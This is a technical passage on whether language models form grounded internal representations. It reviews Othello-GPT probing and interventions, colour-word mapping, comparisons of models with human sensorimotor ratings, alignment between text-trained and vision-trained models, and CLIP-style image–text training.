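The best-known test to include intervention used a small model of a board game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello because a short program can compute every fact about the game's world. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. The list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but finding out who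 holds them requires working through all the flips.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a model with eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers, only to predict the next token in Othello games. They trained one version on about 80% of a collection of 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a single token, with 60 tokens covering every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. Nothing in the input indicated that the game has a board, or that C4 is next to C5.

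On unseen games, the move that the version trained on random games rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. For the version trained on championship games, which had far less data, the figure was 5.17%. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02%.

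They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, compared with roughly 27% to 29% on an untrained network. A probe with one extra nonlinear step was wrong on only 1.7% of squares, or about one per board, when it read the vectors after the seventh layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on 26.2% on the untrained network, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on the moves.

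For the intervention, the researchers picked a square, such as one with a white disc on it, and edited the model's vector until the probe read a black disc there. If x is the vector and L is the probe's penalty for failing to report the altered board, each small edit is

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α sets the size of the step. Networks learn by the same method, but here the vector changes while the parameters stay fixed. One edit is not enough, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit and partly restore the original board. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

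If the altered board allowed, say, nine legal moves, the researchers took the model's nine most probable moves and counted how many were wrongly included or left out. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 0.12 errors. The unedited predictions, scored against the same altered boards, averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and the average was 0.06 errors, against 2.59 for the unedited predictions. The second result is more impressive because the model could not have seen these positions in training, so it could not have remembered what usually follows them.

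Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear. But in 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that it is linear if one labels the discs "mine" and "theirs", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". These labels make sense for a model that predicts legal moves, since the same calculation then works on every turn.

Garg rechecked both versions against a floor that records which player placed each disc but ignores all flips. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", the floor is 0.80 and the linear probe scored 0.74, so U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. That probe provides no evidence of a board. With "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the gap, so the model's vectors reflect the flips. The nonlinear result evidently depends a lot on how the probe is trained. Garg's nonlinear probe recovered only 45%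 of the gap, whereas the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported would amount to about 90% against the same floor.

According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes can also read which discs the current move flips, and editing the model along directions found by linear probes changes its behaviour. Even a single-layer network develops a linear representation of the board, though deeper networks develop a stronger one.

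Othello-GPT shows that training on token prediction alone can produce internal states that track the situation underlying the tokens, and that the model uses these states. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on this kind of evidence when they suggest that pretraining might be enough for content in limited domains. But Othello is an unusually favourable domain, because the moves completely determine the board and no game in the training data contains an illegal move. Text about elections or dogs leaves out most of the situation it describes and is sometimes false.

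### Rules or a patchwork of shortcuts

A model with an accurate internal board could still work out the legal moves in different ways. It might apply something like the general rule, checking each direction for a line of trapped discs. Or it might have learned many special cases that happen to cover nearly all the positions that come up. Either method would give a very low error rate on ordinary games.

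The impossible boards are evidence for the rule, since special cases learned from real games should fail there more often. More evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues edited the squares one at a time and recorded how far each edit lowered the probability of the model's preferred move. In the version trained on random games, almost no squares mattered except those that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned some strategy.

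Neither experiment rules out a mixture of rules and shortcuts. A more direct check is to compare the moves the model gives after different sequences that lead to the same position with the same player to move. Legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is, so a model that had learned the rule would give the same set of moves after each sequence, while one using shortcuts tied to particular sequences would give different sets.

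Recent work on Othello offers several ways to tell the two apart. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) fine-tunes pretrained language models on Othello and has them generate two consecutive moves. The second move must be legal after the first has been played, so a model that handles only familiar next moves is more likely to make an error.

*From States to Dynamics* (2026) sorts illegal moves into six kinds by how much computation on the board is needed to detect them. A move onto an occupied square is easy to detect, because the square already appears in the list of moves or is one of the four in the centre. Detecting that a move traps nothing requires knowing the current colours of whole lines of discs. One set of linear probes reads what is on each square, and another reads whether a move is legal and, if not, which rule it breaks. A model that relied on shortcuts should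 separate the easy violations from legal moves much better than it separates the hard ones.

*MetaOthello* (2026) varies the game's rules. It defines a game as a triple g = (B₀, V, U), where B₀ is the starting board, V determines which moves are legal and U determines how a move changes the board. Changing U but keeping the 64 squares produces games in which the same sequence of moves leads to different boards. A network trained on several such games therefore can't rely on one fixed association between moves and boards.

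For models trained on ordinary language, the equivalent worry is that a probe has only detected patterns in wording. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent whether a statement is true along a single direction in their vectors. Garg found that for statements comparing two numbers, counts of letters and words alone predicted truth with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, because a sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. But when Garg trained a classifier on the same counts for number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translation, its accuracy fell to 0.49, which is chance. The published probes reached 0.97 on that transfer. Wording can't explain this, so the models probably have a state that tracks truth, or at least something closely correlated with it, across different subjects.

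A model that has learned more than shortcuts can still perform much worse on unfamiliar data, as Garg's main experiment shows. Small transformers had to estimate an effect from several simulated studies, which requires inferring how much the true effect differs from study to study. When Garg changed the data so that random noise dominated, the models' prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold. In the largest model, the R² of a probe for the quantity needed to weight the studies correctly fell from 0.64 to 0.40.

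However, the best score that the data allowed had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47. The model's share of the available gap was 78% before the change and 82% after it, so its representation was about as good as before and the data had become less informative. The predictions did get worse relative to what was achievable. Before the change, the error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knows the hidden quantity, and afterwards it was more than twice as large. A model can apparently keep a good representation and still use it badly, and only examining the model's internals can distinguish this from a failure to represent the quantity well.

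### Mapping words onto colours and directions

An Othello board is a very simple world, and Othello tokens mean nothing outside it. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) used ordinary words to test whether the relations a model learns from text among colour words or direction words match the relations among the colours or directions. If they do, a few examples connecting words to the world should be enough for the model to map the other words correctly.

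They tested OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes, and its much larger successor GPT-3. These models are now outdated, but the experimental design is still useful. For directions, the prompt contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, each followed by a word such as "northeast" for the position of the 1. For colours, it contained RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, followed by colour names. Some words were left out of the examples. The prompt might include "north" and "east" but test the model on "south", or include mostly shades of red but test it on a blue. They did not update the models' parameters.

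Many web pages list colour names next to their RGB codes, so GPT-3 could have memorised that (255, 0, 0) is red. A good score would then not be evidence of how its colour vocabulary is structured. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the space, which gave every colour name a new code but kept the distances between colours the same. In the rotated world, memorised codes give wrong answers, but the relation between navy and blue is as helpful as before. They compare this to being lost in the woods when someone points east and tells you it is north. You would reasonably conclude that south is to the west. As a further control, they assigned names to points at random, so that the relations were useless too.

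GPT-3's first answer was correct for words missing from the examples at the following rates:

| Words | True world | Rotated world | Scrambled world | Guessing among the words of that kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms, such as "left" | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

Rotation made almost no difference to the scores, whereas scrambling cut them by half or more. GPT-3 was evidently using relations between words and relying little on memorised codes. Its mistakes also support this, because when it named the wrong colour, its answer was on average much closer to the right one than a randomly chosen colour would have been. The GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on directions and spatial terms.

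The scores are modest, even though the scoring was generous enough to count "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". The colour prompts also contained 63 examples rather than just a few.

This experiment is the closest a text-only model has come to Harnad's zebra example, in which the word "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". GPT-3 placed some words using examples and others by their relations to those words. But the examples linked the words to digits and grids, which are also text, so GPT-3 still could not have picked a red apple out of a bowl. Patel and Pavlick conclude more cautiously that one might be able to ground a model like this with little data, because so much of the structure is already in place.

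If the relations among colour words in text fit a rotated colour space as well as the true one, those relations alone cannot determine which colour "red" refers to. Something else has to determine it, such as a set of examples, a camera or the history of the word.

### Comparing models with human ratings

The smell of a flower is harder to write down as numbers than a colour or a direction. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models with people on about 4,442 words, using existing ratings from thousands of people on 18 scales. Seven scales were not directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, including smell, touch and awareness of one's own body, and five concerned action with different parts of the body, such as the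 hands or torso. The models were all from 2023. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

To compare a model with a person, the researchers calculated how far apart each pair of words was in the model's ratings and in the person's, and then correlated the two sets of distances. The average correlations for the OpenAI models were:

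| Model | Non-sensory scales | Sensory scales | Motor scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two Google models together averaged about 0.31 on the non-sensory scales and under 0.1 on the other two groups of scales. These figures look low partly because individual people also disagree with each other.

Xu and colleagues therefore also checked on which scales a model agreed with a person about as well as two people agree with each other. GPT-3.5 reached this level on four of the seven non-sensory scales and PaLM on two, but neither reached it on any sensory or motor scale. GPT-4 reached it on all seven non-sensory scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five motor scales. The title's claim about sensorimotor features thus fits the text-only models better than it fits GPT-4.

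An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports correlations for individual scales, using ratings averaged over many people. The median for GPT-3.5 was 0.64 on the non-sensory scales and 0.35 on the sensory and motor ones. The medians for GPT-4 were 0.77 and 0.57. The correlation on the visual scale rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. Xu and colleagues link such gains to GPT-4's training on images, but acknowledge that they could not isolate this cause because the companies have published little about how the models differ. Their follow-up also provides evidence against this explanation. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images cannot be necessary for ratings of that quality.

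It is also unclear how much these ratings reveal about grounding. When the researchers asked the models how strongly they experienced a word through the senses, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how strongly human beings experience it. A model can answer that from reports, much as a person who has never smelled a lily can say that lilies are fragrant. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already encodes.

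Later work shows that the gap can shrink a great deal without new contact with the world. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human sensory and motor ratings. On English words, the correlation between the model's pattern of distances and the human one rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.577. The Dutch data covered only the senses, yet the match on motor features also improved, from 0.105 to 0.345.

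This breadth suggests that the model learned more than a list of numbers for particular words. But when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on sensory information in a question-and-answer format, its ratings of individual words came hardly any closer to the human ones. If fine-tuning had given the model a better general representation of touch or smell, more of the benefit would probably have carried over from one task to the other. The model probably learned, in part, how people use a rating scale. Its new information came from people's reports, so by Harnad's standard it was no closer to being grounded.

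A rating for "table" on its own mixes furniture with tables of data. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) collected ratings for 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each. They found that people's ratings shift with the sentence, and that ratings of isolated words mostly reflect the dominant meaning. GPT-4's ratings matched human ones reasonably well when it was given the sentence. People agreed less about action than about perception, with an average correlation between one rater and the rest of roughly 0.5 for action and 0.64 for perception. Some of the models' apparent weakness on motor features may therefore be noise in the human data. Unlike a plain correlation, comparing models with pairs of people, as Xu and colleagues did, allows for this.

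How researchers question a model makes a still larger difference. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract nouns such as "justice". When asked to list whatever came to mind, the models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people do. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.38 with human answers, while the answers of two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97. When the models rated nouns on named scales, the best came within about 0.1 of the human level.

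Chlapanis and colleagues then examined the internal activity of two versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and found patterns that correlate with human ratings of how sensory or social a word is. Amplifying a sensory or social pattern made the model list more properties of that kind. The information was therefore present and could affect the output, even though the models used it less than people do when not asked for it.

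## Comparing text-trained models with vision-trained models

Researchers can also test a text-only model by comparing it with a model trained only on photographs. If both have learned the same internal structure, text may already carry much of what perception would add, and connecting words to pictures would mostly require translating between two sets of vectors.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

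*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and captions are like two sets of shadows cast by the same events. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

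They support this with a proof for an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Certain networks learn to give two items similar vectors if the items often occur together. The similarity they aim for is

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

up to a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b close together. If dogs and leads occur together four times as often as they would by chance, K is log 4, whether one counts pictures or words. Both networks therefore learn the same similarities.

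Real captions do not match pictures one to one. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They still expect language models to achieve "some notion of grounding" in the visual domain without any paired data. They compare this to a problem William Molyneux posed in 1688, when he asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. They think the person could not do so at first, but after seeing for a while could easily match the shapes to earlier experiences of touch. Similarly, they do not mean that a language model could process a photograph straight away.

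### Counting shared neighbours

The vectors of two models differ in length, and their individual numbers have no common meaning, so one can't compare them directly. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They take n pictures with captions, run the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and find the k nearest neighbours of each item in each model. If A(i) is the set of neighbours of picture i and B(i) the set of neighbours of its caption, the item's score is

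s(i) = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

which is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of s(i) over all items. Here is an invented example with five items and k = 1:

| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf | Cat | 0 |
| Wolf | Dog | Dog | 1 |
| Cat | Dog | Dog | 1 |
| Bus | Lorry | Lorry | 1 |
| Lorry | Bus | Bus | 1 |

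The mutual score is 4/5, or 0.8, while random neighbours would give 0.25 on average. The models differ on the dog, which looks most like the wolf but is written about more like the cat. With k = 2, the dog's neighbours could be the wolf and the cat in both models, and this difference would disappear. With k = 4, each set contains all the other items, so the score is 1 whatever the models have learned. The score is therefore a finer test when k is small compared with the number of items.

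Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared the 10 nearest neighbours of each in language and vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to match those of vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, against about 0.01 for random neighbours. They left open whether 0.16 is a strong match.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports alignment scores between pairs of models. On the same Wikipedia pictures, two vision models scored 0.54, while a vision model and a language model scored 0.14. Scores between vision and language models rose above 0.3 on two collections with cleaner captions. This was higher than the score between the two halves of CLIP, even though CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, but well below the roughly 0.5 for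 two models of the same kind.

### The score in a larger collection

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They compared DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that learns from pictures without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA:

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
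|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

A small collection inflates agreement because it contains few alternatives. Suppose the query is a side view of a red sports car, and the collection has only one other car. That car will probably be the nearest neighbour in both models. Among 15 million pairs there are many cars, so the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model. The two neighbours then differ, even though both are good. Koepke and colleagues confirmed that neighbours get closer as the collection grows. Between 1,024 and a million items, the average similarity of a picture to its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and that of a caption from 0.50 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

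Models can still agree in a larger collection. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The picture–text score also stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the collection. For 15 million pairs that is 150,000 neighbours, so the two models agree on the broad region around an item but rarely on what is closest to it. The original experiment was also a coarse test, because it compared ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is about 1%.

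This also affects how to read a partial defence of the hypothesis, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to Koepke and colleagues, that paper corrected several similarity measures for network size and found that the evidence for global convergence mostly vanished, while local neighbourhoods still matched. Koepke and colleagues reply that each neighbourhood was again about 1% of a small collection, and so not very local.

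It is less certain that more capable language models align better with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones align with DINOv2 less than the original trend predicted from their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst and colleagues found the trend again when they used good captions. Across 21 language models, alignment had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test, and 0.59 when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. But each of their comparisons used only 1,024 pairs, so they showed the trend only for coarse agreement.

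### Whether captions are to blame

Some of the mismatch comes from captions leaving things out. A person describing a beach may mention the dog but not the boats. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats each caption as a noisy measurement of a scene and averages the vectors of several captions. Averaging five captions instead of using one raised the 10-neighbour score of the language model Pythia-6.9B from 0.118 to 0.211. On video clips, the score rose from 0.038 with one caption to 0.154 with twenty.

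Kutlu also found a problem with using pairs of language models as a standard of comparison. Both models usually process the same caption, so their inputs share wording as well as a scene. Kutlu measured the effect with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the similarities among all the items at once. The median CKA between two language models was 0.57 when they processed the same caption, but 0.19 when they processed different captions of the same picture. The high scores of language-model pairs in Koepke and colleagues' experiment may therefore be partly due to shared wording.

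After correcting for caption noise, Kutlu estimated a CKA of 0.67 between Pythia-6.9B and DINOv2 on photographs. The highest CKA between DINOv2 and a vision model from another family was 0.68, so the gap had almost closed. On video clips the gap remained, at 0.55 against 0.68. Two other language models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-7B and BLOOM-7B1, did worse on both photographs and video.

Koepke and colleagues instead tried longer captions, up to 500 words per picture, and the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Picture–text agreement was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by ranking all the distances between items. They explain that CKA depends mostly on a few broad differences, such as those between animals and vehicles, which would also explain Kutlu's more favourable result. However, when distances were ranked within single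 categories, agreement was 77–85% of the level between vision models. Text-trained and vision-trained models therefore share a good deal of structure within categories too, though less than two vision models do.

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, offer more evidence of finer agreement. They used a collection in which people had chosen between two computer-generated pictures for the same prompt. For every pair of models, the vectors of the prompts and pictures predicted each other better when the pictures were the preferred ones. This is suggestive, but a rejected picture may lack something the prompt mentions, in which case fairly coarse agreement would be enough to explain the result. Turning pictures grey did not weaken the match, but deleting the main objects or the background did. Scrambling the words of the captions made their vectors much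 harder to predict from the pictures. The shared structure therefore reflects content more than surface appearance.

### Rotating a word from one model into another

A neighbour score is a correlation, so it does not show that either model uses the shared structure. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) intervened with a recent tool called the Jacobian lens to test whether models use it.

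For each word, the lens finds the change to a layer's vector that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at that position or later. One could find it by trial and error. Nudge one number in the vector, run the rest of the network, and see how the score for "dog" changes. If a nudge of 0.1 raises the score by 0.2 on average, the entry for that number is 2. The full list of entries is the steering direction for "dog". Calculus gives all the entries at once:

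v = Jᵀu.

Here u is the list of weights that turns the model's final vector into a score for "dog". J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each number in the final vector changes when each number at the chosen layer changes, averaged over many texts. The result is an approximation that works best for small changes and covers only part of what a model does. When Anthropic blocked the patterns the lens identifies in its model Claude, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

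Every model has its own coordinates, so a direction from one model has to be translated before it means anything in another. Murphy and Brostow used only a rotation to do this, which can turn or mirror a set of directions but can't stretch it. "Elephant" is therefore as close to "rhino" after the rotation as it was before. This means a single rotation can work for many words only if both models arrange the words in much the same shape.

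Researchers fitted a rotation from the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, to those of Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, using 1,446 words that excluded the objects they planned to test. They then took Llama's direction for "elephant" minus its direction for "dog" and rotated the difference into Qwen3-VL. When they added the rotated difference to Qwen3-VL's vectors for a photograph of a dog, the model answered that the picture showed an elephant.

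In a picture with a dog on each side, researchers altered the vectors for one half and asked the model about both. Across 24 object swaps and four source models, one of which had also been trained on images, the answer changed only for the altered half in 92% of tests. The success rate was 100% with Qwen3-VL's own direction and 0% with a rotation fitted on mismatched words. Answers to questions about the object's attributes, which didn't name the object, also shifted to fit the new one 74% of the time, so the vector did more than make the model output the new object's name.

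But Qwen3-VL learned from pictures and text together, so its visual vectors may have acquired their word-like arrangement from the text. To rule this out, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. These classifiers sort pictures into 1,000 numbered categories, and the Jacobian lens gives a direction for each category, as it does for each word. The researchers fitted a rotation using the names of nearly 600 categories and tested it on 120 others.

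All 437 pairs of a language model and a classifier showed some transfer in both directions. A rotated word direction multiplied the odds of the right category, relative to the others, by about 20. On Murphy and Brostow's logarithmic scale, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. Transfer from classifiers to language models reached 20%. About two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers' scores also went to closely related categories. The intended category beat all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. So a direction for one breed of dog would mostly favour dogs in general, which fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that agreement is strongest at the coarse level.

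The control removes text from the classifiers' training, but not human concepts. People chose the 1,000 categories and labelled the pictures, so the classifiers learned categories that roughly match English nouns. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which learn without labels, failed this test even with simple classifiers attached, although their ordinary vectors partly match those of language models. Murphy and Brostow conclude that a model needs training all the way through to a meaningful output. Alternatively, the labels may have supplied part of the shared structure.

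### When convergence is provable

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, worked out conditions under which separate models must agree. Their theorem covers joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn from pairs of inputs, called views, and give both views in a pair similar vectors. A second part of the training penalty stops the model from giving every input the same vector.

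Suppose there is a world with finitely many states z. One model receives a picture of each state and another a caption, and different states never produce the same picture or the same caption. Suppose also that both models learn from pairs that link the same states equally often. Then picture and caption are just two names for z, and the two training problems are the same problem. If its best solution h(z) is unique apart from rotation, fully trained models satisfy

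f_image(picture of z) = Q₁h(z) and f_text(caption of z) = Q₂h(z),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are rotations. One rotation then translates every vector of one model into the other's.

Real captions violate the theorem's assumptions, since many different beaches fit "a dog on a beach". The theorem is more useful for explaining why language models only partly match vision models. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction resembles a JEPA whose pairs are the beginning of a document and what follows. The two parts share the writer's style as well as the subject, so the model uses part of its vector to encode style, which has no counterpart in a picture. Two captions of the same scene by different people, by contrast, share little except the scene.

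A text model trained on pairs of descriptions of the same picture matched DINOv2 as well after 21.6 million samples as a next-token model did after 900 million, about 42 times as many. With more data, a version with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 on the original Wikipedia test, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. However, the test had only 1,024 pairs. The training text also carried visual information that ordinary text lacks, because the descriptions were grouped by picture and an image-captioning model had written two of the three for each picture. The results show that text can hold much of the structure in DINOv2's representations, but not that ordinary writing conveys it as efficiently.

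### Similar vectors, different reasoning

Even if two models' representations matched closely, the models might not use them in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. It divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Similarity was higher on questions that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, perhaps because there are fewer ways to solve a problem correctly.

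Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode a question in similar ways but reason about it differently. The evidence for different reasoning is indirect. Late layers could also differ because each model is preparing output in its own vocabulary. Murphy and Brostow found that the steering directions of different language models match better in later layers, with CKA rising from 0.50 to 0.78. Models might therefore have similar directions for producing each word but combine them differently when they solve a problem.

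A more serious concern is that language models with similar architectures can evidently have similar representations of the same text without having learned anything. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random parameters, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. This matters less for comparisons between vision and text models, since an untrained text model matched a vision model no better than chance in Balestriero and LeCun's experiments.

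### From similarity to reference

The evidence for agreement on broad categories is strong, because the agreement holds across larger collections, different measures and intervention. Agreement on fine detail is still disputed. Koepke and colleagues used millions of pictures with one caption each, while Kutlu averaged several captions per scene but used at most 5,000 scenes. Testing millions of pictures with several independent captions each would show how much of the remaining mismatch is due to the captions.

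Under the information-plus-selection standard, the agreement between text-trained and vision-trained models is evidence that a text-only model's states carry information about how things look, since it is hard to see why they would otherwise match a vision model's states. The agreement is not evidence about what those states are for, because that depends on how training selected them.

Similarity alone also cannot establish reference. If two towns have identical street plans, a map of one fits the other equally well, but it is still a map of the town the surveyor measured. Similarity is also symmetric. A language model's state for "dog" and a vision model's state for "dog" resemble each other equally, but neither is about the other.

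The experiments also needed someone to specify which items correspond. Murphy and Brostow supplied matched lists of words, and every neighbour score depends on knowing which caption belongs to which picture. This requirement is weaker than the rotated colours in Patel and Pavlick's experiment might suggest, because an irregular shape, unlike a perfectly round one, fits its outline in only one way. Balestriero and LeCun matched their text model to a vision model using only the shape of each set of vectors, without any pairs. The correct category out of 100 was among the first five guesses 64% of the time. Such matching still requires a vision model that has processed pictures.

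By Harnad's standard, a text-only model is no closer to picking out an apple, but giving it that ability may take less data than starting from nothing. Developers already rely on this when they train a small projector that connects an image encoder to a language model. "A dog on a beach" should carry over more easily than the dog's exact pose, which few captions mention.

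## Connecting words to images and video

Models trained on text and models trained on images already sort things into similar broad categories, which gives developers a starting point for connecting words to pictures. They can train two networks to match pictures with captions, or convert pictures into vectors that an existing language model can process. They can also train a single model on pictures and text from the start, or mark the part of each picture that a word names. Many systems combine these methods.

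### Matching pictures with captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs one vector. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. For each batch of pairs, training adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from the other captions' vectors.

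Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, which is 1 when their vectors point the same way. The penalty is

L = ½ (L_image + L_text), where

L_image = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ)] and

L_text = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(j, i)/τ)].

L_image is low when the model matches each picture to the right caption, and L_text is low when it matches each caption to the right picture. Training also adjusts the temperature τ. The smaller τ is, the more a small difference in similarity counts.

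Here is an invented batch of two pairs, with τ = 0.1:

| | "a dog on a sofa" | "a bus in the rain" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the dog | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Photograph of the bus | 0.5 | 0.7 |

For the dog photograph, the right caption gets a probability of exp(8) / (exp(8) + exp(6)), or 0.88. The right caption for the bus photograph also gets 0.88, so L_image is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. In the columns, the right photograph gets 0.95 for the dog caption and 0.73 for the bus caption, so L_text is about 0.18. The total penalty is 0.15. Much of it comes from the similarity of 0.6 between the dog photograph and the bus caption. If training lowers that similarity to 0.3 and leaves the others unchanged, the penalty falls to 0.05.

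Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to write captions for pictures. It learned slowly because it had to predict the exact words, and the same picture can have many different captions. A simpler model that predicted which words would occur, in any order, learned to recognise standard categories of object three times as fast. Training the model to match pictures with captions, instead of predicting words, made learning another four times as efficient.

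Matching pictures with captions needs no hand-labelled data, and the trained model can sort photographs into categories chosen after training by comparing each photograph with the categories' names. But CLIP only scores how well a picture and a text fit, so it cannot describe a picture or answer a question about one. Training also encourages CLIP to encode only enough detail to tell the captions in a batch apart. If no other caption in the batch mentions a dog, encoding which end of the sofa the dog is on does not reduce the training penalty.

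### Translating pictures for a language model

A projector turns an image encoder's output into vectors of the kind a language model receives for tokens. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used the simplest projector, a single linear layer. If h is the encoder's vector for part of a picture, the language model receives Ph, where P is a table of adjustable weights. Their language model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and had learned only from text. With CLIP as the encoder, GPT-J received 144 of these vectors for each picture, followed by the words "A picture of". Merullo and colleagues trained P on captioned pictures and left GPT-J and the encoder unchanged, so GPT-J could describe a picture only by using what it had already learned from text.

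They compared encoders that had received different amounts of language in training. For photographs of 50 kinds of animal, they counted how often GPT-J's caption named the right animal:

| Image encoder | Language in its training | Right animal named |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Full captions | 59% |
| NF-ResNet50 | Category labels | 43% |
| BEIT | None | 13% |
| NF-ResNet50 with random parameters | None | 0.4% |

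When GPT-J named the wrong animal, its answer was about equally close in meaning to the right one with all three trained encoders. The wrong answers averaged about 0.8 on a scale of relatedness where random pairs of words score about 0.4. BEIT therefore gave GPT-J enough information to place an animal among similar ones, but usually not enough to name it. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT trained further on labelled categories, its captions improved greatly and beat CLIP's on one of the two caption collections. Training on labels evidently helps an encoder separate things that look alike but have different names.

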